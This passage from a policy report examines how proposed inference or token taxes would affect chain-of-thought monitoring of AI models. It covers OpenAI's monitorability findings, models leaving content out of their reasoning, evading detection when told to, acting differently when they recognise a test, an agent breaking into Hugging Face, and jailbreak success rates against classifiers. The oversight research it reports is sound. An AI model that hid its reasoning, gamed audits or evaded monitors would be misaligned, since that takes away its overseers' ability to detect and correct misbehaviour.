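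Inference scaling also helps monitors. When OpenAI let a monitor use more computing to reason for longer, its predictions improved, and they improved faster if the monitor could read the other model's chain of thought.

Korbak and colleagues had worried that developers' choices in training might erode monitorability. OpenAI checked two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. This was reassuring about reinforcement learning at the scale of 2025, but the results for larger pre-trained models were less reassuring.

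### A smaller model that reasons for longer

OpenAI pre-trained a family of models with amounts of compute that varied by a factor of 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers ran each model at many levels of reasoning effort and measured its capability by its average score on three tests (GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME and Codeforces programming problems). They then compared the monitorability of equally capable models.

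A model with more parameters does more arithmetic for each token, so it can work out more before it writes anything. A smaller model has to write out more of the steps to reach the same answer. OpenAI found that a developer could run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort, get about the same capability, and be able to monitor it better. But the smaller model needs more inference compute in total. OpenAI calls this extra compute a "monitorability tax", though it is not a government tax.

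The following invented example uses the rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

| | Parameters | Tokens per answer | Inference compute per answer | Capability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 100 billion | 2,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | Medium | Lowest |
| Small model, high effort | 10 billion | 60,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | Medium | Highest |
| Large model, more effort | 100 billion | 6,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | Slightly higher | In between |

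The small model writes 30 times as many tokens as the large model at low effort, but each token takes a tenth of the arithmetic, so its answer uses three times as much compute. This threefold increase is the monitorability tax in the first sense. A flat charge per token would be 30 times as high for the small model.

OpenAI also uses the term in a second sense, which the last two rows illustrate. A developer willing to use three times as much compute could instead get a longer answer from the large model. That answer would be slightly more likely to be correct but harder to monitor. The tax in this sense is the capability the developer gives up by choosing the small model. OpenAI reports that this loss is small and the gain in monitorability is much larger.

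The compute saved by training a smaller model could offset part of its extra inference. If both models in the example train on 10 trillion tokens, the large one takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the small one 6 × 10²³. The difference equals the small model's extra inference on about 6.8 billion answers. A service that answers 100 million questions a day would reach that number in 68 days, but a specialised service might never reach it. The developer saves this compute only if it doesn't train the large model at all, which is unlikely for a company competing to build the most capable system.

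The trade also has a limit. It works when the large model would have run at low effort, because a smaller model can then match it by reasoning for longer. At high effort, the large model may be able to do things that the small one can't do with any number of tokens, as Snell and colleagues found with the hardest mathematics problems. Developers will therefore find it easiest to improve monitorability this way in everyday work and hardest in the most demanding tasks, where the model's capabilities are probably also the most dangerous.

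The evidence has weaknesses too. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, possibly by chance. The capability tests were similar to the models' training tasks, so the tradeoff could be different on less familiar work. OpenAI also didn't consider response time, although a customer might not want to wait for 60,000 tokens.

### Astra writes less, and monitors learn less from it

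OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The accompanying *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Even with access to the full context, monitors did significantly worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

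Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI says this was not intentional, according to Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. Less text would by itself lower monitorability, but Astra scores worse than Sol even when the two write similar amounts, so making it reason for longer would probably recover only part of the loss.

OpenAI warned that if later models showed similar declines, it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Its safety overview also gave some reasons for calm. Much of the worrying evidence came from tests in which researchers had told Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI saw no sign that the model could hide its reasoning in a code inside ordinary text, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. However, it is harder to confirm that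 Astra breaks fewer restrictions when it writes down less of its reasoning.

A related ability is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what to put in its chain of thought, such as an instruction to solve a problem without mentioning a particular word in its reasoning. Low controllability is good for oversight, because a model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't leave out evidence of misbehaviour either. In March 2026 OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at following these instructions. In two families of open models, larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell quickly with more training after pre-training and with longer reasoning.

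Astra did much better. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. These tests measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show that Astra leaves things out without being asked. But the results make a clean chain of thought weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Forty minutes of mathematics without written steps

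AISI has tested how hard a problem models can solve without any written reasoning. It measures difficulty by estimating how long the problem would take a student who is good at mathematics competitions. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI had tested could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

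For comparison, the AIME exam gives students three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each. In 2024, o1 needed long chains of thought to do well on that exam. By this rough measure, Astra can solve harder problems than the typical AIME question without writing any steps.

The figure may be too high. When AISI first tested Astra, it warned that some of the problems might have appeared in the training data, so the model could have remembered answers instead of working them out. Competition mathematics is also a narrow test. Planning a fraud or sabotaging a research project involves different skills, and AISI's result doesn't show how long a plan Astra could make for either without written steps.

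Models can still do far more when they write. AISI's hacking tests found a time horizon of about 14 hours with a budget of 50 million tokens. That horizon measures how long an expert would take on a different kind of task, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that long, complicated attacks still require a lot of writing.

AISI found that recent models are also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

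### Why models need to write less

In November, OpenAI looked for the causes. Monitorability is hard to measure at every stage of training, so the researchers measured two stand-ins: what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pre-training, as measured by lower perplexity, and some changes in model architecture improve reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

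The link with pre-training fits the earlier results on model size. A model that predicts text better has learned to do more useful work per token, so it can skip steps that a weaker model must write out. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that text prediction and the ability to skip written steps improve together, and wants all leading developers to publish figures for both. If the recent acceleration in pre-training continues, models may need written reasoning for fewer tasks.

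Architecture can have a similar effect. A looped model passes its internal calculations through the same layers several times before writing each token, so it can complete more steps in a row without writing. Mills cites a report in The Information that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and might have made its reasoning less transparent, but OpenAI disputes that account. Outside researchers have had few ways to study the question. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) identifies only one family of open models, Ouro, that reasons well and lets researchers change the number of loops.

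The finding on reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with the March result that more post-training was associated with less control. The two studies used different models, and "more reinforcement learning" can involve many different tasks and rewards. Reinforcement learning may therefore have no single effect on controllability, which would leave developers some room to improve it.

OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect because a model that can solve a problem silently might still write out its reasoning, and a model that can control its reasoning might not do so. Even so, OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

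### How long the evidence will last

The optimistic reading is that written reasoning helps safety and that developers can preserve it, at some expense, by running smaller models for longer, asking follow-up questions and training models to reveal more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested the last approach by training models to keep as much information as possible about their final output in the chain of thought. The method restored much of the monitorability that some models had lost, for instance because training had compressed their reasoning or because a monitor's judgements had influenced their training. It also made the behaviour of models without such losses easier to predict on three safety tests.

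*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* found that training models to reason in fewer tokens mostly preserved monitorability, and that the losses depended on how much the training compressed the text. Developers may be able to remove repetition with little loss of oversight, but the risk grows when they remove reasoning steps.

On a pessimistic reading, written reasoning is disappearing however much developers pay. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on reading its models' reasoning, even though its safety strategy depends heavily on doing so. Paying for more tokens helps only if those tokens are informative, and a model that has already worked out the answer can fill a long chain with text that reveals nothing about how it did so.

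The usual reply, a version of which OpenAI makes about Astra, is that dangerous tasks are difficult, so a model has to write out its reasoning to complete them. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring failed on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families even when they needed the written reasoning to reach the answer. Those models are much weaker than Astra, so the failure rate may differ, but the problem is easy to understand. A model planning to steal money might need to write out the dates and amounts of the transfers, but it wouldn't need to write why it was making them.

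The optimistic reading seems right for long agent runs today. These runs still depend on a lot of written reasoning, and AISI considers monitoring useful, though it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. For short tasks the pessimistic reading is already more convincing, and the tasks that count as short are getting harder. One jump from 6 minutes to 40 isn't enough to establish how fast this trend will continue, but the connection with pre-training is a better reason to expect that it will.

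That connection also strengthens the case for putting part of a tax on training. If better pre-training makes models harder to oversee, it puts other people at risk before any customer buys a token. A charge per FLOP would reflect that risk only roughly.

Monitors may eventually learn from a model's internals some of what they now learn from its text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) studied models that replace written reasoning with a few internal states, which reduces the computation they need. It tested whether a monitor could detect that a model had relied on a hint, either by examining the model's internal numbers or by translating those states back into words. Success depended more on the task and on how much access the monitor had than on whether the model reasoned in text. The tests covered mathematics and question answering,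 which are very different from supervising an agent for 15 hours. Outsiders also generally can't see a commercial model's internal numbers.

Competition makes it harder for any one developer to preserve readable reasoning. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki, one of Korbak's co-authors, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Their 2025 paper asked developers to measure monitorability and report it, and the EU's Code of Practice provides for such a report to the European Commission's AI Office. But a developer that chooses a more readable model must still pay for the extra inference, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

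## ChatGPT's model router: what happens to reasoning when it costs more

No government has taxed inference in any of the ways proposed in 2026, so nobody has seen how developers and users would respond. The nearest evidence comes from ChatGPT, where OpenAI decides how much reasoning hundreds of millions of people get by default. In August 2025, OpenAI began automatically sending some of their questions to a reasoning model. Four months later, it stopped for people on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan.

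### Letting software decide when to think

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one from a menu. GPT-5 added a router, which chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router considers the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals including when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether the answers were correct. These signals mostly reflect what is good for the user. OpenAI doesn't list any signal for benefits to other people, such as producing reasoning that a monitor can read.

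On 10 August, three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman reported that the share of users using a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) comments on how few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o to a more capable model. Before the launch, 93% of Plus subscribers didn't use a reasoning model on a given day, although they could select one without paying extra for each message.

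The router probably caused much of the increase, but other things changed in the same few days. GPT-5 was new and people were trying it out. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reports that OpenAI at first sharply cut paying customers' reasoning quotas, then raised them to 3,000 messages a week after complaints and let users choose the mode again. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) reports that Altman gave the figures to explain why OpenAI was raising the limits. His message didn't mention the router.

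### Why OpenAI scaled it back

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, its plan at about $5 a month. These users would get the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected reasoning from a menu. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT release notes* that the change was "to maximize choice", although users could already choose.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites WIRED's reporting on the reasons for the rollback. An unnamed source said that the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat experience. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* infers that the motive was to save money.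 That is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

Paying customers kept the router for another nine months, until OpenAI retired automatic switching for the Plus and Pro plans on 14 September 2026. ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons. By the end of October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, these customers used a slider to set how much reasoning the model did, while free and Go users had an optional "Think" setting.

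OpenAI also shortened the model's reasoning for users who had asked for it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 January 2026 it lowered the thinking time of GPT-5.2's Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster responses. It made another small cut to Standard on 3 February. The January change also reduced the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI took 25 days to restore it. A developer can evidently shorten a model's reasoning for a very large number of users by changing a setting, without training a new model.

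In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that sent sensitive and emotional messages to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care with them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system chose the model separately for each message (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 3 October OpenAI announced that it had improved GPT-5 Instant to handle signs of acute distress as well as the reasoning model did, and that it would send those messages to Instant instead.

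By OpenAI's account, it replaced reasoning with training without making the answers worse. OpenAI had stopped relying on the reasoning model for these messages two months before the December rollback, although news reports presented the loss of this safety routing as a result of the rollback. If a tax made reasoning more expensive, developers might also replace reasoning with training for other safety behaviour. The answers could remain just as good, but a monitor would have less reasoning to read.

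### How far the episode resembles a tax

OpenAI didn't charge anyone more for reasoning tokens during this period. Waiting seems to have driven users away, and a tax wouldn't make them wait longer. Altman's figures are counts of people, not tokens, and they end four months before the rollback, so they don't show how far the use of reasoning fell afterwards. They also don't show whether the change made ChatGPT less safe.

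The episode is more useful for working out who would respond to a tax. Businesses that pay by the token would see the higher price on their bills, but a tax on tokens used by subscribers and free users would fall first on OpenAI. It could respond by raising the subscription fee, cutting quotas or making less reasoning the default. Changing the default would be an easy way to save money, because few people switch from it even when doing so is free. This is an inference from how OpenAI responded to other costs, but a tax would create the same incentive.

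OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shorten reasoning without any tax. Longer reasoning costs more and annoys users who want a quick reply. OpenAI added an "Answer now" button that interrupts the model's thinking. A token tax would add to these pressures, and people who prefer quick replies might not object to shorter reasoning.

### What buyers do when the price changes

Price elasticity is the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by 1%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives preliminary short-run estimates just above one. At that elasticity, a 10% levy that the seller passed on in full would reduce token use by 9% or 10%, close to the 9% fall for a customer with a fixed budget. The effect of a tax could be smaller if the estimates partly reflect customers switching to a rival model, because a tax would raise the rival's price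 too.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, finds that demand as a whole is inelastic, meaning that use falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. But sensitivity to price varies widely among users. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists and developers running routine jobs move to cheaper models. This makes it more likely that a tax would reduce casual use more than profitable attacks.

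*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as models without reasoning. Some of that premium may pay for a better model rather than for the reasoning itself, but people who accept such prices are unlikely to give up reasoning over a 10% levy. If the cost of a given result continues to fall 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, that decline would also offset the levy's 10% price increase in about two weeks.

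None of these estimates separates customers who run fewer tasks from customers who allow less reasoning on each task. This distinction matters most for safety, because a company that keeps its agent running but sets its reasoning to the lowest level may lose some oversight, while a company that stops using AI to write birthday greetings loses none.

### Training models to think in fewer words

Developers can shorten reasoning during training by subtracting a small penalty from the model's score for each token it writes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.01 points per thousand tokens. A 2,000-token check that raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 93% adds 0.03 points on average and subtracts 0.02, so training favours the check. If the developer doubles the penalty, the check subtracts 0.04 points and training favours skipping it.

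A tax on tokens would give the developer a reason to raise the penalty. If the developer kept the penalty in proportion to the price of tokens, a 10% tax would raise the penalty for the check to 0.022, and the model would still learn to make the check. The tax would have to exceed 50% before the model learned to skip it. A flat charge per token could pass that threshold easily on a cheap model, where 50 cents per million tokens may be several times the price. The score in this example also doesn't reflect what a monitor could learn from the check, so the model would drop an informative check as readily as an uninformative one.

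Developers already had reasons to economise in 2025. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared how many tokens different models used on the same knowledge questions, mathematics problems and logic puzzles. Open models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many as closed ones. Newer closed models used fewer tokens than their predecessors, which Nous Research attributes to developers' wish to cut inference costs. Newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen used more.

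The motive is an inference, and the sample was small, with five knowledge questions and six mathematics problems. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is an example of economical reasoning. On a problem about apples on six trees, it used 268 reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek's R1-0528 averaged 3,104. Both found the right answer, 220. OpenAI's model left out unnecessary words and most formatting, and checked its result fewer times.

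A monitor could still follow the shorter version, because it contained the equations in order. When Nous Research asked which continent Brazil is on, R1's reasoning included speculation about whether the user had a school assignment and whether to mention the southern hemisphere, while gpt-oss-120b just restated the question and answered it. Cutting such remarks is harmless on a geography question, but when a user requests help with a toxic chemical, a monitor may need to see the model's guess about why the user is asking.

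### The same computing in a tenth of the tokens

A developer can also avoid a token tax without reducing the computing at all. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the parameters they use are called active. Take a smaller model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 20,000 tokens to solve a problem, and a larger one with 1 trillion that needs only 2,000. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the smaller model uses

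2 × 10¹¹ × 20,000 = 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP,

and the larger one uses

2 × 10¹² × 2,000 = 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

Suppose the price per token is proportional to the computing, so that a million tokens cost $1 from the smaller model and $10 from the larger. Each answer then costs 2 cents before tax. The rate of the FLOP tax below is invented for the comparison:

| Tax on one answer | Smaller model, 20,000 tokens | Larger model, 2,000 tokens |
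|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per million tokens | 1 cent | 0.1 cent |
| $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.4 cent | 0.4 cent |
| 10% of the bill | 0.2 cent | 0.2 cent |
| 10% of the bill, if the larger model costs $5 per million tokens | 0.2 cent | 0.1 cent |

The flat token tax is ten times as high on the smaller model's answer, although both models do the same amount of arithmetic. It raises the price of the smaller model's answer to 3 cents and the larger model's to 2.1 cents, so a customer who had no preference before the tax would now choose the larger model. That would make oversight harder, because OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer is easier to monitor than an equally capable larger one. The tax also rewards developers for training larger models, and training the larger model on the same text would take ten times as much compute.

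A FLOP tax doesn't favour either model, and neither does a percentage levy as long as prices follow the cost of computing. Prices often don't, because sellers charge what customers will pay. Du's reasoning premium may be an example. In the last row of the table, the seller of the larger model halves its price to win customers, which also halves its levy.

The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter is also approximate. It omits the computation for attention over earlier tokens, which grows as an answer gets longer, so an exact FLOP tax would be somewhat higher for the smaller model than for the larger one.

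Developers could go further and move the reasoning out of the text. Suppose a looped model with 100 billion active parameters passes each token through its layers four times and therefore needs only 5,000 tokens for the same problem. It still uses 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the FLOP tax stays at 0.4 cents, but the flat token tax falls from 1 cent to a quarter of a cent. An agent could also write a short program to do a long calculation on an ordinary processor, using few tokens and little of the AI chips' time.

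Nobody has seen a developer do any of this to avoid a tax. Better pre-training already lets models skip written steps, and the savings in computing and waiting time would usually matter more than a small tax. A large flat charge on a cheap model would matter more, because it could be the biggest part of the bill.

### When the safety work is itself inference

A developer that wants to keep its models under control has to run other models as monitors and as classifiers that look for forbidden requests and answers. It also has to test systems before release. A tax on all inference would make this work more expensive too.

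Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are among the few safeguards with published figures for the compute and refusals they add. They are separate models that screen what users ask and what Claude answers, trained on examples generated from a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic reported in January 2025 that the classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased inference compute by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

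A year later Anthropic described a successor that adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude. A check of the model's internal numbers, which takes very little computing, screens every conversation, and a more expensive classifier examines only the suspicious ones. For every $100 spent on running Claude, a 10% tax would have added $2.37 to the cost of the original classifiers, but only 10 cents to the cost of the new ones. Anthropic made this saving without a tax. A developer that pays for its own computing, and whose customers dislike delays, has enough reason to make safeguards efficient.

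A monitor can add many tokens but little compute. Suppose a monitor with 10 billion active parameters reads all 20,000 tokens that the smaller model wrote in the earlier example. That takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a tenth of what the smaller model used. The monitor would raise a FLOP tax by 10%, but it would double a flat tax on every token processed. The internal check in Anthropic's newer system reads no additional tokens, so a token tax would favour it over a monitor that reads the reasoning. However, the two can detect different things, and a developer may need both.

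A tax on sales to customers would not apply to the monitor if the developer ran it internally, but an outside testing company that buys tokens would still pay it. Running each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks ten times at the $10 average would cost $7,100, and a 10% tax would add $710. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add $17,750 if every run used its full 50 million tokens. Such a charge would discourage the large test budgets that revealed how dangerous newer models are.

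However, more expensive computing doesn't always lead to less spending on safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, by quevivasbien, summarises a mathematical model of developers who compete to build a dangerous technology and split their spending between performance and safety. If the developers are identical, the effect of a price change depends on how safety and performance respond to more spending on both. If safety improves faster than performance, cheaper computing makes the developers safer, and a tax does harm. If systems get harder to keep safe as they become more capable, a tax that shrinks both budgets makes the outcome safer.

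The second condition seems more likely for the most advanced systems, because their reasoning is quickly becoming harder to monitor, but nobody has measured it. The model also gives a reason to be careful about exempting small companies. Helping a developer that is behind generally does less for safety than helping the leader, because it brings the two into closer competition and both then spend less on safety. Several token tax proposals would give smaller companies this kind of help.

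### Keeping a tax away from useful reasoning

Exempting reasoning tokens, the most obvious protection, would remove most of what a risk tax is supposed to reach. If 99% of an answer's tokens are reasoning, the government would tax only the remaining 1%, and a long hacking run might go almost untaxed. A developer could make even more tokens exempt by having its agent write whole programs inside its reasoning, then using ordinary software to copy them out.

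An inspector would also need to know which tokens were reasoning. Nous Research found that the counts companies reported were often unreliable. Some companies counted only the length of a summary, and others reported more reasoning tokens than the whole response contained. Irwin and colleagues note that users and auditors see only a model's outputs, so a company that charges by the token can inflate the count. An exemption for reasoning tokens would add an incentive to overstate their number.

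A credit for safety compute is more precise, because the government would subtract the cost of classifiers, monitors and tests from the amount owed. But developers would then want to label as much work as possible as safety work. For example, a second model that reviews an agent's code may catch sabotage, but it also catches ordinary mistakes, so customers would pay for the review anyway. The amount of compute is also a bad measure of protection. Anthropic would have received about 24 times as much credit for its original classifiers as for the more efficient ones that replaced them.

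It would be better to reward results. quevivasbien suggests tying a tax or subsidy to conduct, for instance with a discount for developers that pass a safety audit. A developer could then use whichever safeguards work best. But developers can game the audit by training on tasks that resemble it, and models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. The auditors would have to keep their tasks secret, replace them often and check how the system behaves with real customers.

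Taxing FLOP instead of tokens addresses the clearest distortion. Long reasoning by a small model would be taxed the same as an equal amount of computing by a large one, and a developer couldn't lower its tax by using a looped model that reasons without producing tokens. According to Irwin and colleagues, large cloud companies already record how much computing their customers use and whether it is for pre-training or inference, so inspectors could start with those records. A developer with its own data centres would have to report its own use, and would be tempted to leave some chips out or run them abroad.

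Even if FLOPs were counted honestly, taxing them wouldn't reward readable reasoning. In the earlier monitorability example, the FLOP tax on the small model would be three times the tax on the large one. That is far better than 30 times under a flat token tax, but it still makes the more transparent choice slightly more expensive than it was.

A charge only on tokens above a set budget per task would exempt ordinary reasoning. With an allowance of 1 million tokens, there would be no tax on the 20,000-token answer, while the tax on a hacking run of 50 million tokens would be $24.50 at Cuban's upper rate of 50 cents per million. This fits the evidence on danger better than a tax on every token, though an allowance in FLOP would avoid favouring large models.

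The rule's weakness is its definition of a task. A user could avoid the tax by dividing the run into 50 tasks of 1 million tokens and passing a summary from each to the next, much as AISI's test software did within a single run. The government could instead add up each customer's daily use, but a hospital with 5,000 employees would then exceed the allowance within hours, and a criminal could open 50 accounts. The rule would probably need an allowance per worker for businesses and identity checks for the largest users, which is a lot of administration to collect $24.50 on a run of this size.

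The remaining option is to keep the tax unchanged and legally require monitoring. Developers running long agent jobs would have to check them with a monitor that meets a minimum standard, however the tax affected token prices. The requirement could also cover internal agents, including the kind that broke into Hugging Face during a test. It would directly protect the oversight that a tax might discourage, whereas the other remedies only make oversight cheaper.

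A developer could meet a badly written duty with a monitor that approves nearly everything, or with long chains of thought that reveal little about why the model acts. The standard should therefore use a score like OpenAI's, which penalises both missed misbehaviour and false alarms, and outside testers should choose the cases. It should not require a minimum number of reasoning tokens, because a model can fill any quota with repetition. The duty would also not affect someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately, and that person would probably not pay the tax either.
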